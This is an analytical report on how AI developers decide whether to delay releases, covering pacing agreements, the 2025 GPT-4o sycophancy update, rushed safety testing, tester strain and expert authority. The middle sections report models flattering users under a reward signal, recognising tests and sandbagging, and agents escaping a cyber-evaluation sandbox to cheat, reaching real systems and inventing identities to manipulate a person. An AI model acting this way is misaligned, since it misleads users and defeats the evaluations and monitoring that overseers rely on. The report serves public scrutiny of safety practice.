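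Antitrust law affects only agreements. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a conspiracy among rivals to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American law against anti-competitive deals. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Pachocki's common limits could face the same problem unless a government adopted them. But a company can stop, and an engineer can resign, without any agreement with competitors, so antitrust law does not give an executive a reason to keep training at full speed.

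Delay also harms people who would have benefited from AI sooner. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He replies that progress would still seem fast under his plan. Suppose, as a simplification, that AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next hundred years. A one-year delay would lose 1% of them, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing everything by about one percentage point. Someone with Hubinger's view of the risk could easily accept that trade. But patients would still die during that year, and the same reasoning cannot justify an indefinite halt, because the lost benefits would keep growing.

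The fear that less careful firms will gain ground is strongest when one company halts alone, and the replacement argument applies the same fear to one employee. Agreements have a similar weakness because they bind only those who join. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questioned whether rivals and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would accept a perplexity limit. Amodei would use regulation to reach companies that refuse to cooperate.

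Regulation may protect the companies that ask for it. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argued that pacing would benefit large developers such as Anthropic because new ones could not afford to comply. This is plausible for audits and risk assessments, which cost a small company proportionally more. But a limit on capability stops the leader first and gives everyone behind it time to catch up.

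Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, particularly under the guidance of a company that was winning and about to sell shares. Coxon also thought companies should not make these decisions alone. The objection applies to any limits developers set for themselves, including Pachocki's. It has less force against Amodei's proposed legislation, under which states could pass stricter laws and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

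## Whether more testing would change the decision

Staff who want to delay a release often want the time for more testing. More testing changes a launch only if the model has a flaw, the tests find it, and executives act on the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, that two more months of testing would find half of such flaws, and that executives would act on 80% of the findings. The chance that the extra testing changes the launch is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%. That may justify a two-month delay if the flaw could cause a disaster, but not if it would only be a minor annoyance.

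### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Much of what outsiders know about the launch comes from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem that OpenAI published a week later.

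The fault began in training. In reinforcement learning, each of the model's answers gets a score that combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, staff added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. They also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when they tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

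A change of weights can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose the update, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which some users receive a new version and staff compare their behaviour with other users'. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely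 to come back to it daily.

The offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions without real users, also looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

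Expert testers also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH off, and three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

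Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test finding. But if executives heard that the model was sycophantic, they overruled a correct diagnosis, which is a different mistake from dismissing a vague impression that the model felt odd.

OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

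The reversal was fast but incomplete. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI released a less validating default model in August. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. Those cases cannot all be blamed on an update that lasted a few days, but they show that excessive agreement can harm people as well as irritate them.

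### A measured gain and an unmeasured doubt

The people who favoured launching had A/B test results to set against the doubters' impression of the model. Those results were less independent than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and also included such ratings among the measures in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in these tests whether or not its answers had improved.

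A larger trial would not have solved this. Quadrupling the number of users roughly halves the statistical error in an estimate of their preferences, but the trial would still have measured only preferences. The company needed a different test, such as showing the model a few hundred bad business plans and counting how many it praised. After the launch, the model told one user that their idea for a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential.

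A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on its own. A delay would probably have helped if staff had used it to finish that work. But executives would have had to take the testers' unease seriously before anyone could measure it, and they in effect gave it no weight because nobody had measured it.

The measured gain was also ambiguous. In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may use a chatbot more, so this doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. But it does mean that a higher rate of users returning is weak evidence that a new version is good for people.

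OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its rules. It can now block a release because of deception, hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods), unreliability or personality problems. The company promised to act on testers' impressions and indirect measurements even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and sometimes run an extra trial with volunteers who give direct feedback.

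The harder part of that promise is holding back a model when it scores well but experienced people distrust it. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it treated bad behaviour as a reason not to release the model, but internal tests had already documented that behaviour. Commercial pressure also continued after the rules changed. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported.

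To preserve such doubts, Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who approves a release also record any "felt unease" and treat it as a prompt to look for flaws in the safety argument. An uneasy executive could still approve the launch, but colleagues could later see the record of that unease.

### Less time to test

GPT-4o's original release in May 2024 was also hurried. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The company sent invitations to a launch party before testing began, and the team fitted the tests into one week. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

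A member of the team that ran the tests gave the newspaper a more favourable account, also anonymously. He said a week was enough to complete them, although the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and had evaluators ready in several cities. It had also agreed with senior executives in April that if the new version produced alarming results, OpenAI would launch an earlier one that had already passed its tests.

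The party is less damning than it sounds because the fallback meant that some version of GPT-4o would launch either way. A bad result could have changed which version the public received, but probably not the date. However, the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time to analyse the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future.

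Eleven months later, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting less time. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days to evaluate o3, a newer reasoning model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

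Some complaints concerned what OpenAI tested as well as how long it spent testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* gives two examples. To estimate what a determined criminal could get out of a model, testers can train it further on specialised data, such as material about biology. OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also worked on checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model still in training. A former technical employee called that bad practice because the public receives a version that nobody has tested.

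OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation complicates the comparison with GPT-4 because computers can run tests overnight that once took people weeks, but people still have to think of a danger before they can automate a test for it.

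TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) relays the most direct evidence in favour of longer testing, which is that people found some concerning capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months. A simple model shows what a shorter test could miss. If a team has the same small chance of finding a flaw each day, and would need *T* days on average, the chance of finding it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). For a flaw that takes 60 days on average:

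| Time spent testing | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% |
| 60 days | 63% |
| 180 days | 95% |

Testers may also need more time than they used to. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said that its testers could still get around the safeguards of every model they had tried but needed far longer than before, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). When safeguards improve, a week of testing without a successful attack is weaker evidence that no attack exists.

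For later models, published dates give only a rough idea of the time available for testing. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra four weeks after first warning about the model's cyber capabilities, but these dates don't show how long testers had the finished model. They do show that the company sometimes takes longer than the "days" reported in 2025.

### Models that recognise a test

The calculation above assumes that tests can reveal a flaw. If a model recognises tests, as Coxon said models routinely do, and behaves well only then, staff could repeat a test for months and become steadily more confident in a wrong conclusion.

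AISI studies whether models can recognise tests and change their behaviour, according to Startmag's *This is how the British government tests chatbots to uncover AI threats*. AISI has also experimented with ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is during a test. A model that hides bad intentions or dangerous skills would look safer than it is.

Some results are still useful. If a model completes a dangerous task, it can do the task, whatever it believed about the situation. But failures and good behaviour become hard to interpret, and a company relies on those results when it argues that a model is safe to release.

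Staff can use extra time to make tests more realistic or to look inside the network for signs that the model recognizes a test. They can also watch employees use the model for real work, where there are fewer cues that it is being tested. Iterative deployment extends this observation to public use, but it exposes people to whatever the tests missed.

Tests can also mislead when the company runs a different system from the one it tested. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that the evaluations companies publish may not represent how they have used their models. He said companies often run models internally with safeguards switched off (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). A good score for the public version is little help in judging the risks of the internal one.

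### Harm during testing

Delaying a release to test a model for longer protects the public from the model only if the tests are safe. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, began when OpenAI's agents got out of the test environment for an internal cyber evaluation. Gioino described the agents' aim as cheating on the evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged that it had intentionally left safeguards off, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing.

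Testers switch off safeguards because they can't learn much about how well a model can hack if it refuses every request for help with hacking, and criminals may find a way around the refusals. As a result, the most informative test of a dangerous capability is often one of the most dangerous to run.

Other organisations had similar accidents. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three in which its models had reached the internet and gained access to real organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, doubling the runs would double the expected number of break-ins. Anthropic blamed badly configured test environments, so better engineering could lower the rate.

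In August, AISI disclosed its own incident, in which agents powered by models from Anthropic and OpenAI took actions nobody had asked for against real people and organisations. One agent invented online identities to persuade a person to approve malicious code. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the actions had failed and that AISI had stopped them quickly. He defended the testing, saying that AISI exists to find such behaviour and that the tested versions were not available to the public.

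Narayan is right that it is better to discover this behaviour in a test than after release. The incidents also changed decisions, leading to several of the pauses of 2026. But the people affected had not agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI acknowledged in August of that year that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

Safer tests also take longer to prepare. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute (AISI) had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It was not ready to resume most evaluation work until around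 the end of September. If a developer keeps its launch date while testers take these precautions, they have less time to run the tests.

### Strain among testers

Tight schedules affect the people who do the testing. On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several AISI employees had taken sick leave because of stress and were receiving counselling, according to SBS's *"AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*. Its sources attributed burnout and low morale to tight deadlines for testing unreleased models and to fear about how quickly the technology was spreading and improving. A Google DeepMind employee said that making AI safer felt like an impossible task.

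AISI had only about 100 employees in May, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, so the absence of several could noticeably reduce how much it can test. The reports don't give an exact number of absent employees or separate the effect of deadlines from other causes. In Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a former employee instead blames the belief that one is working on the world's most important problem, which can make a workplace stressful and sometimes toxic.

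The work can also be unpleasant. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, by Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, examines the mental health of red teams, the testers who play malicious users to find out what a model will do. More time per model would ease the deadlines, but it would not make this role-play easier and could mean more of it.

Strain on staff affects the quality of a release decision because some of the evidence comes from human judgement. The GPT-4o testers noticed something that the automated evaluations had missed. An exhausted tester may be less likely to notice such things, or less willing to argue about them the week before a launch. When experienced staff leave, the developer loses their judgement.

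Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that AISI cannot approve or ban a model. Its findings matter only if developers act on them. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, said that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back. Testing can therefore improve a model's safeguards without changing whether or when the company releases it. Staff who say that testing works may mean only that it improves safeguards.

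### Records that would settle the question

The GPT-4o update became public knowledge because it went badly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often testers had said an earlier version felt off, only for users to be happy with it. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how much weight the testers' unease deserved.

A company could find out whether testers' concerns predict trouble by recording every concern before launch and checking later what happened. Suppose 2 of the 10 updates that testers had doubts about caused serious trouble, compared with 1 of 50 other updates. Doubts from a tester would then indicate a 20% risk instead of 2%, which would justify at least a short delay. If the two rates were about equal, executives would have good reason to rely on the measurements rather than testers' doubts.

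The same record could show whether longer testing is worthwhile. For each release, the company would publish when testers received the model, whether it was the final version, which safeguards were on, and how many hours people spent testing it. It would also publish the date of every serious finding and what changed as a result. Readers could then see what the company would have missed if it had stopped after a week. Comparing only the total length of testing would be misleading, because a sensible company spends longer testing the models that worry it most.

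Developers have reasons to avoid keeping such a record. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits over ChatGPT by November 2025, and a record showing that managers overruled a tester would help the people suing. A company would have to keep details of dangerous capabilities confidential, but it could still publish the number of concerns, their dates and their outcomes, and let outside assessors who already work inside the company check these against the full record.

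## Whose expertise counts: credentials, status and job role

A company that keeps no record of its testers' concerns needs another way to decide whose doubts to take seriously. Expert testers thought the April 2025 version of GPT-4o felt off, but they had no figures to support their judgment, and OpenAI launched it anyway. Colleagues might have listened more closely to someone who had written a well-known paper or worked more closely on training the model. They might also defer to someone with a senior title, although having the power to decide doesn't mean knowing whether a model is safe.

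### Doctors, licensed engineers and AI researchers

Medicine and parts of engineering deal with this problem by licensing people. A doctor needs a medical degree, supervised training and a licence, which a regulator can take away. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer usually needs an accredited degree, two exams and about four years of experience.

The licence comes with duties. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and, if someone overrules them in a way that endangers life or property, to tell their employer and any other appropriate authority. Licensed engineers can also refuse by withholding their seal, which the law requires on the plans for many structures. The project then stops until the employer finds another licensed engineer willing to risk their own licence.

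| Feature | Doctors | Licensed engineers | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Degree, supervised training, licence | Degree, exams, experience, licence | Whatever the employer asks for |
| Code of conduct | A regulator enforces it | A licensing board enforces it | Voluntary codes and company rules |
| Duty to the public | Mainly to patients, with some wider duties | Public safety comes first | Only what the general law requires |
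| Power to refuse | Can decline to give a harmful treatment | Can withhold the seal | Can decline the work and risk the job |

Computing societies have also published codes of ethics, but the codes don't bind researchers who never join, and expelled members can keep training models.

The comparison is a little unfair to AI researchers, because most American engineers have no licence either. States generally exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing. Airliner designers mostly rely on a regulator to approve the aircraft rather than on a licence of their own. Software engineers could take a professional licensing exam from 2013, but the American exam board dropped it in 2019 because so few did.

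Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020), in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, suggested a new regulated profession, the "AI architect". An accredited architect would certify that a system was trustworthy, much as a chartered civil engineer certifies a structure, and could face disciplinary or court action for failing in their duties. Their main argument is that an employee who objects has few options at present, but a company that needed the architect's certificate would have to deal with the objection. The proposal resembles the binding code that Strümke and colleagues proposed.

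A licensing exam needs agreed answers. A civil engineer can calculate the load on a beam and add a published safety margin, but nobody can calculate in the same way whether a model will pursue its developers' intentions. An exam written today could check whether candidates know the current tests, including ones that models can recognise as tests. The examiners would probably have to come from the companies whose staff they were examining.

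Another option is to set rules for evidence instead of licensing people. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, including independent verification. He wants researchers to require stronger evidence for a claim when being wrong would do more damage. Aircraft designers follow the same principle when they aim to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't think AI researchers can use a figure like that, because they lack the accident statistics and well-defined failures it is based on.

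In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers himself. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is small, and he calculates that the true share citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. Still, when nobody else has checked a result, readers have to rely heavily on the reputation of whoever produced it.

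### What AI researchers have instead of a licence

In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 people who had recently published AI papers, and 71% had a doctorate (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). But 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the share with doctorates may be different among company staff. A doctorate is also only weak evidence that someone can judge a release, though it is evidence that they can do research.

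Publications let strangers assess a researcher's work, although companies keep some of their safety research private. Colleagues can also see who made a difficult training run succeed, while outsiders usually can't. Jacob Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). His work at two leading developers was enough to make people pay attention without a professional body vouching for him.

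Staff with the scarcest skills have bargaining power because a company that fears losing them has a reason to listen. But they can also use that power to ask for more money, more chips or a faster launch. Colleagues with equally rare skills can ask for opposite things, and nothing obliges them to agree on what they would all refuse to do.

Suppose a company needs any one of ten qualified people to sign off on a doubtful test result, and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the company will probably get its signature. If an enforced code raised each person's chance of refusing to 98%, all ten would refuse about 82% of the time. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a company can still easily find someone to sign even when most of the group would refuse.

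Many researchers feel some responsibility. Two thirds of the people O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed agreed that those who create AI systems should be held responsible for their real-world impacts. No organisation makes this a binding rule for its members. The survey also suggests that some hold a narrower view of responsibility. When asked what worried them most about AI, nearly a quarter mentioned malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use, while fewer mentioned problems with the technology or its makers.

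Researchers in universities and companies agreed at similar rates that computer scientists are best placed to understand AI's risks. In Abbott's terms, this is a claim to jurisdiction, and other experts dispute it. Professional forecasters put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity below 1%, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which relays a New York Times article. A December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10% and their average 18%, smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied.

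The forecasters have experience predicting events and the researchers know the technology, but neither group has a track record on human extinction. The wording of the question also matters. Only 3% of O'Donovan's respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, but a person could put the risk at 10% and still worry more about something more likely, such as fraud or unemployment.

### The certainty trough

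The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the engineers who developed guidance systems for nuclear missiles. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he argued that the people who produced the evidence about a missile's accuracy often trusted it less than the people who relied on it. The engineers knew how many assumptions went into each test, while people committed to the programme who saw only the results had fewer reasons for doubt. People further away, such as opponents of the programme and supporters of rival weapons, were more uncertain again.

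MacKenzie used the term "certainty trough" for a pattern in which uncertainty is high among the people closest to the work, lower among those at a middle distance and high again among those furthest away. For an AI model, the closest group would be the researchers who train and test it, and the furthest would be academic critics. The middle group would be people who believe in the product and read summaries of the tests, such as product managers, executives, investors and enthusiastic customers. If the pattern holds, the most confident person at a launch meeting may be someone who did not see the problems that came up in testing.

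The best recent evidence on how views vary with distance from frontier AI developers is an interview study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI developers, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came from other companies and non-profits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and how to govern them.

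Twenty of the 25 thought automated AI research was among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about how close it was. Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to it through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changed the direction of the field. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

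This is weak evidence against the certainty trough, even though the people building the technology were more confident than people further away. Academics who doubt the companies' approach belong at the far end of MacKenzie's curve, where he also expected uncertainty, and the study did not include the people in the middle. It also measured confidence in what AI will be able to do, but someone can be sure that a model will become more capable while having little idea whether it will be safe. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who sees no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, seems to be in roughly that position.

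Participants offered several possible reasons for the divide. A former company researcher said that seeing progress from the inside, and watching old objections fail, had made fast progress easier to believe in. Others mentioned selection, since "deep believers" often leave universities for frontier developers. Sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Academics face pressure in the other direction, and one said that anyone raising these scenarios at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The views of company staff deserve extra weight if their greater confidence comes from seeing unreleased models, but not if it comes from believers having taken the jobs.

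The study cannot separate these explanations. Field and colleagues found ten participants through recommendations and contacts from a training programme for alignment researchers, which also funded the work. One person coded the interviews, and the researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants into the categories for their charts.

O'Donovan and colleagues interpret their survey as support for MacKenzie's idea, concluding that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. Their evidence is weak, partly because they did not measure how close each respondent was to the development of a model. On a question about training data, only 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the British public. That result doesn't refute MacKenzie, because the public isn't his middle group.

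Some company researchers are openly unsure. In September 2026 Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast and was "honestly not sure", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). A staff survey at Anthropic is harder to interpret. It found that 58% of employees expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, a figure that the outside commentator thezvi, in *AI #191*, thought should have been over 95%. The 58% is the share of staff who expect the discovery, not how confident each employee is, so it doesn't show that insiders were less certain than thezvi.

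Public statements may also hide what people think. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase their concerns to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, some of the confidence that outsiders notice in the middle of the curve reflects only how people choose to speak in public. MacKenzie's idea gives companies a reason to ask confident colleagues how they know what they claim, but nobody has yet shown that the trough exists at a frontier AI developer.

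### Experts without authority

Older research on AI ethics staff shows the effects of hiring people for their judgement without giving them power over the product. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023 for *Minimum Viable Ethics*, including engineers, product managers and researchers at eight companies. Most of the companies sold business software or ran social media. The paper does not name them or identify any as a frontier AI developer.

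The participants could measure problems fairly freely, but fixing them was harder because a fix could conflict with a product team's goals or delay its launch. An applied scientist brought in before a major launch was told that the product would ship in three months and "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". This happened even though the company had clear ethics guidelines and a formal release process.

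Ethics staff had more success when they described a problem as a matter of legal compliance or product quality. They asked for less when a concern was neither, which is why Ahlawat and colleagues speak of "minimum viable ethics". Required reviews before release gave them more leverage than friendly requests. Some saw their job as providing good information and thought that product managers, who also had to consider cost and usefulness, should make the final decision. A safety researcher at a frontier developer could reasonably take the same view if the managers use the information.

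*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023), a qualitative study of ethics workers at technology companies, found that company policies often had little connection with what teams did. Unlike a licensed engineer, who can point to a rule when refusing, these workers had no formal structure behind them and had to rely on personal influence and charm. Pressing colleagues to change a product in this way put them at high personal risk, which could be especially acute for people from marginalised backgrounds.

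The problem extended beyond ethics teams. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, in several kinds of organisation across five continents. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even engineers in relatively strong positions often could not resolve their concerns, partly because their own situation was insecure and partly because the organisation's incentives favoured carrying on. The researchers concluded that engineers need collective power as well as help in spotting ethical problems.

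All three studies describe the technology industry as it was before the safety frameworks, partial releases and training pauses that came in the following years. Their samples were not designed to represent frontier developers, where safety staff now run tests that company policy requires before some releases.

### Status inside the companies

In September 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do and what motivates them, published filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. One complaint in the interviews was that these companies celebrate people who build things more than people who urge caution. Such a difference in status can affect a release without anyone breaking a rule. If colleagues admire the team that ships and only tolerate the team that objects, ambitious engineers will want to join the team that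 ships.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. Nanda stays in his job because he thinks his work directly reduces the danger, smartmania.cz reports.

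But Palisade chose whom to interview, and it approached people through its own contacts. Members of safety teams are over-represented, and Palisade had published only 12 of the 22 interviews it filmed. It acknowledges that the sample is not representative. The only person from Anthropic in the series is Jeffrey Ladish, who left that company and founded Palisade. Palisade also has a cause to promote. Palisade Research's fundraising post *Help keep AI under human control* describes briefing policymakers and building a communications team to reach the public through video.

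In a discussion of whether warnings about AI are marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said viewers should be suspicious of her because the company pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. That reason for suspicion applies at least as much when employees praise their employer as when they criticize it.

Some evidence goes against the complaint. Company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues said their leaders raised the dangers of automated AI research themselves and encouraged staff to discuss them. One contrasted this with academia, where people feared for their funding. Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki signed the July 2026 letter asking for ways to slow AI research, so urging caution in public is at least compatible with holding a very senior position.

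None of this directly contradicts the complaint, since a company can welcome discussion of risk and still praise successful launches most. The ethics staff in Ahlawat's study described one reason a company might do so. A product team can promise a 20% improvement on the company's main goal in a quarter, but the ethics staff had no comparable figure for the harm they prevented.

An outside researcher could settle much of this with company records. They could compare promotions, pay rises and shares of computing power between safety staff and people who make models more capable, matching them by experience and starting level. A gap would not prove that managers disliked caution, because the two groups do different work. Following the same people before and after they opposed a launch would be more informative. If objectors were promoted as often as similar colleagues who kept quiet, and received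 equally good projects, the complaint would be much weaker.

### Finding out whose judgement is better

A company could find out whose judgement deserves weight by asking people for predictions and scoring them. Before each release, it would ask pre-training researchers, safety staff, product managers and outside experts how likely specific events are, such as someone getting around the main safeguard within a month or the company having to withdraw the model.

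The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a safety researcher gives an 80% chance that someone will get around a safeguard and a product manager gives 30%. If someone does, the researcher scores 0.04 and the manager 0.49. One event is little evidence, but after a few hundred predictions the company would know whether doctorates, job roles or years of experience went with better judgement.

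The same questions would test the certainty trough if executives and customers answered them too. Confident answers from people in the middle would fit MacKenzie's idea, and poor scores would show that their confidence was misplaced. To learn why company researchers and academics disagree, someone could question researchers when they leave a university for a frontier developer and again a year later. If they were already confident when they left, selection explains more of the divide than anything they saw at the developer.

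Companies would have to hide the predictions from anyone who could influence the outcome, such as the engineers who repair the safeguard. Scores also work only for events that happen fairly often. Someone who predicts failed safeguards well may be no better than a colleague at judging the chance of a catastrophe, and a company cannot wait for several catastrophes to compare their predictions.

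## Whether pay and shares affect judgement

Staff who own shares in an AI developer usually lose money when it delays a release, at least for a while. They often know the most about whether a delay is necessary. Their shares could lead them to keep quiet about a danger or to underestimate it.

### How pay works

AI developers pay technical staff a salary and grant them equity, a stake in the company that usually consists of stock options or restricted stock units. An option lets the employee buy a share later at a price the company fixes when it makes the grant, so the option gains value as the share price rises above that level. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they meet certain conditions.

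Employees earn both kinds of equity by staying, commonly over four years, a process called vesting. Anyone who leaves early gives up any unvested equity, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic. Equity also matters outside the research teams. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job with a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 and described equity as a major part of the pay, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*.

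Staff at a private company have no public market for their shares, so the company occasionally buys some back or finds investors to buy them. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone with two years' service, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it was worth about 24 times as much, though each share had risen by less because the company had issued new ones. Anyone who sold in 2025 to become less dependent on the company therefore missed a large gain on those shares.

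Reuters reported that OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. An earlier sale was pending in November 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, which they can sell on the stock market after vesting. Alphabet's value depends heavily on advertising, so a delayed AI model should reduce the value of their shares by a smaller percentage than it would for OpenAI's staff.

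### What Anthropic's listing changed

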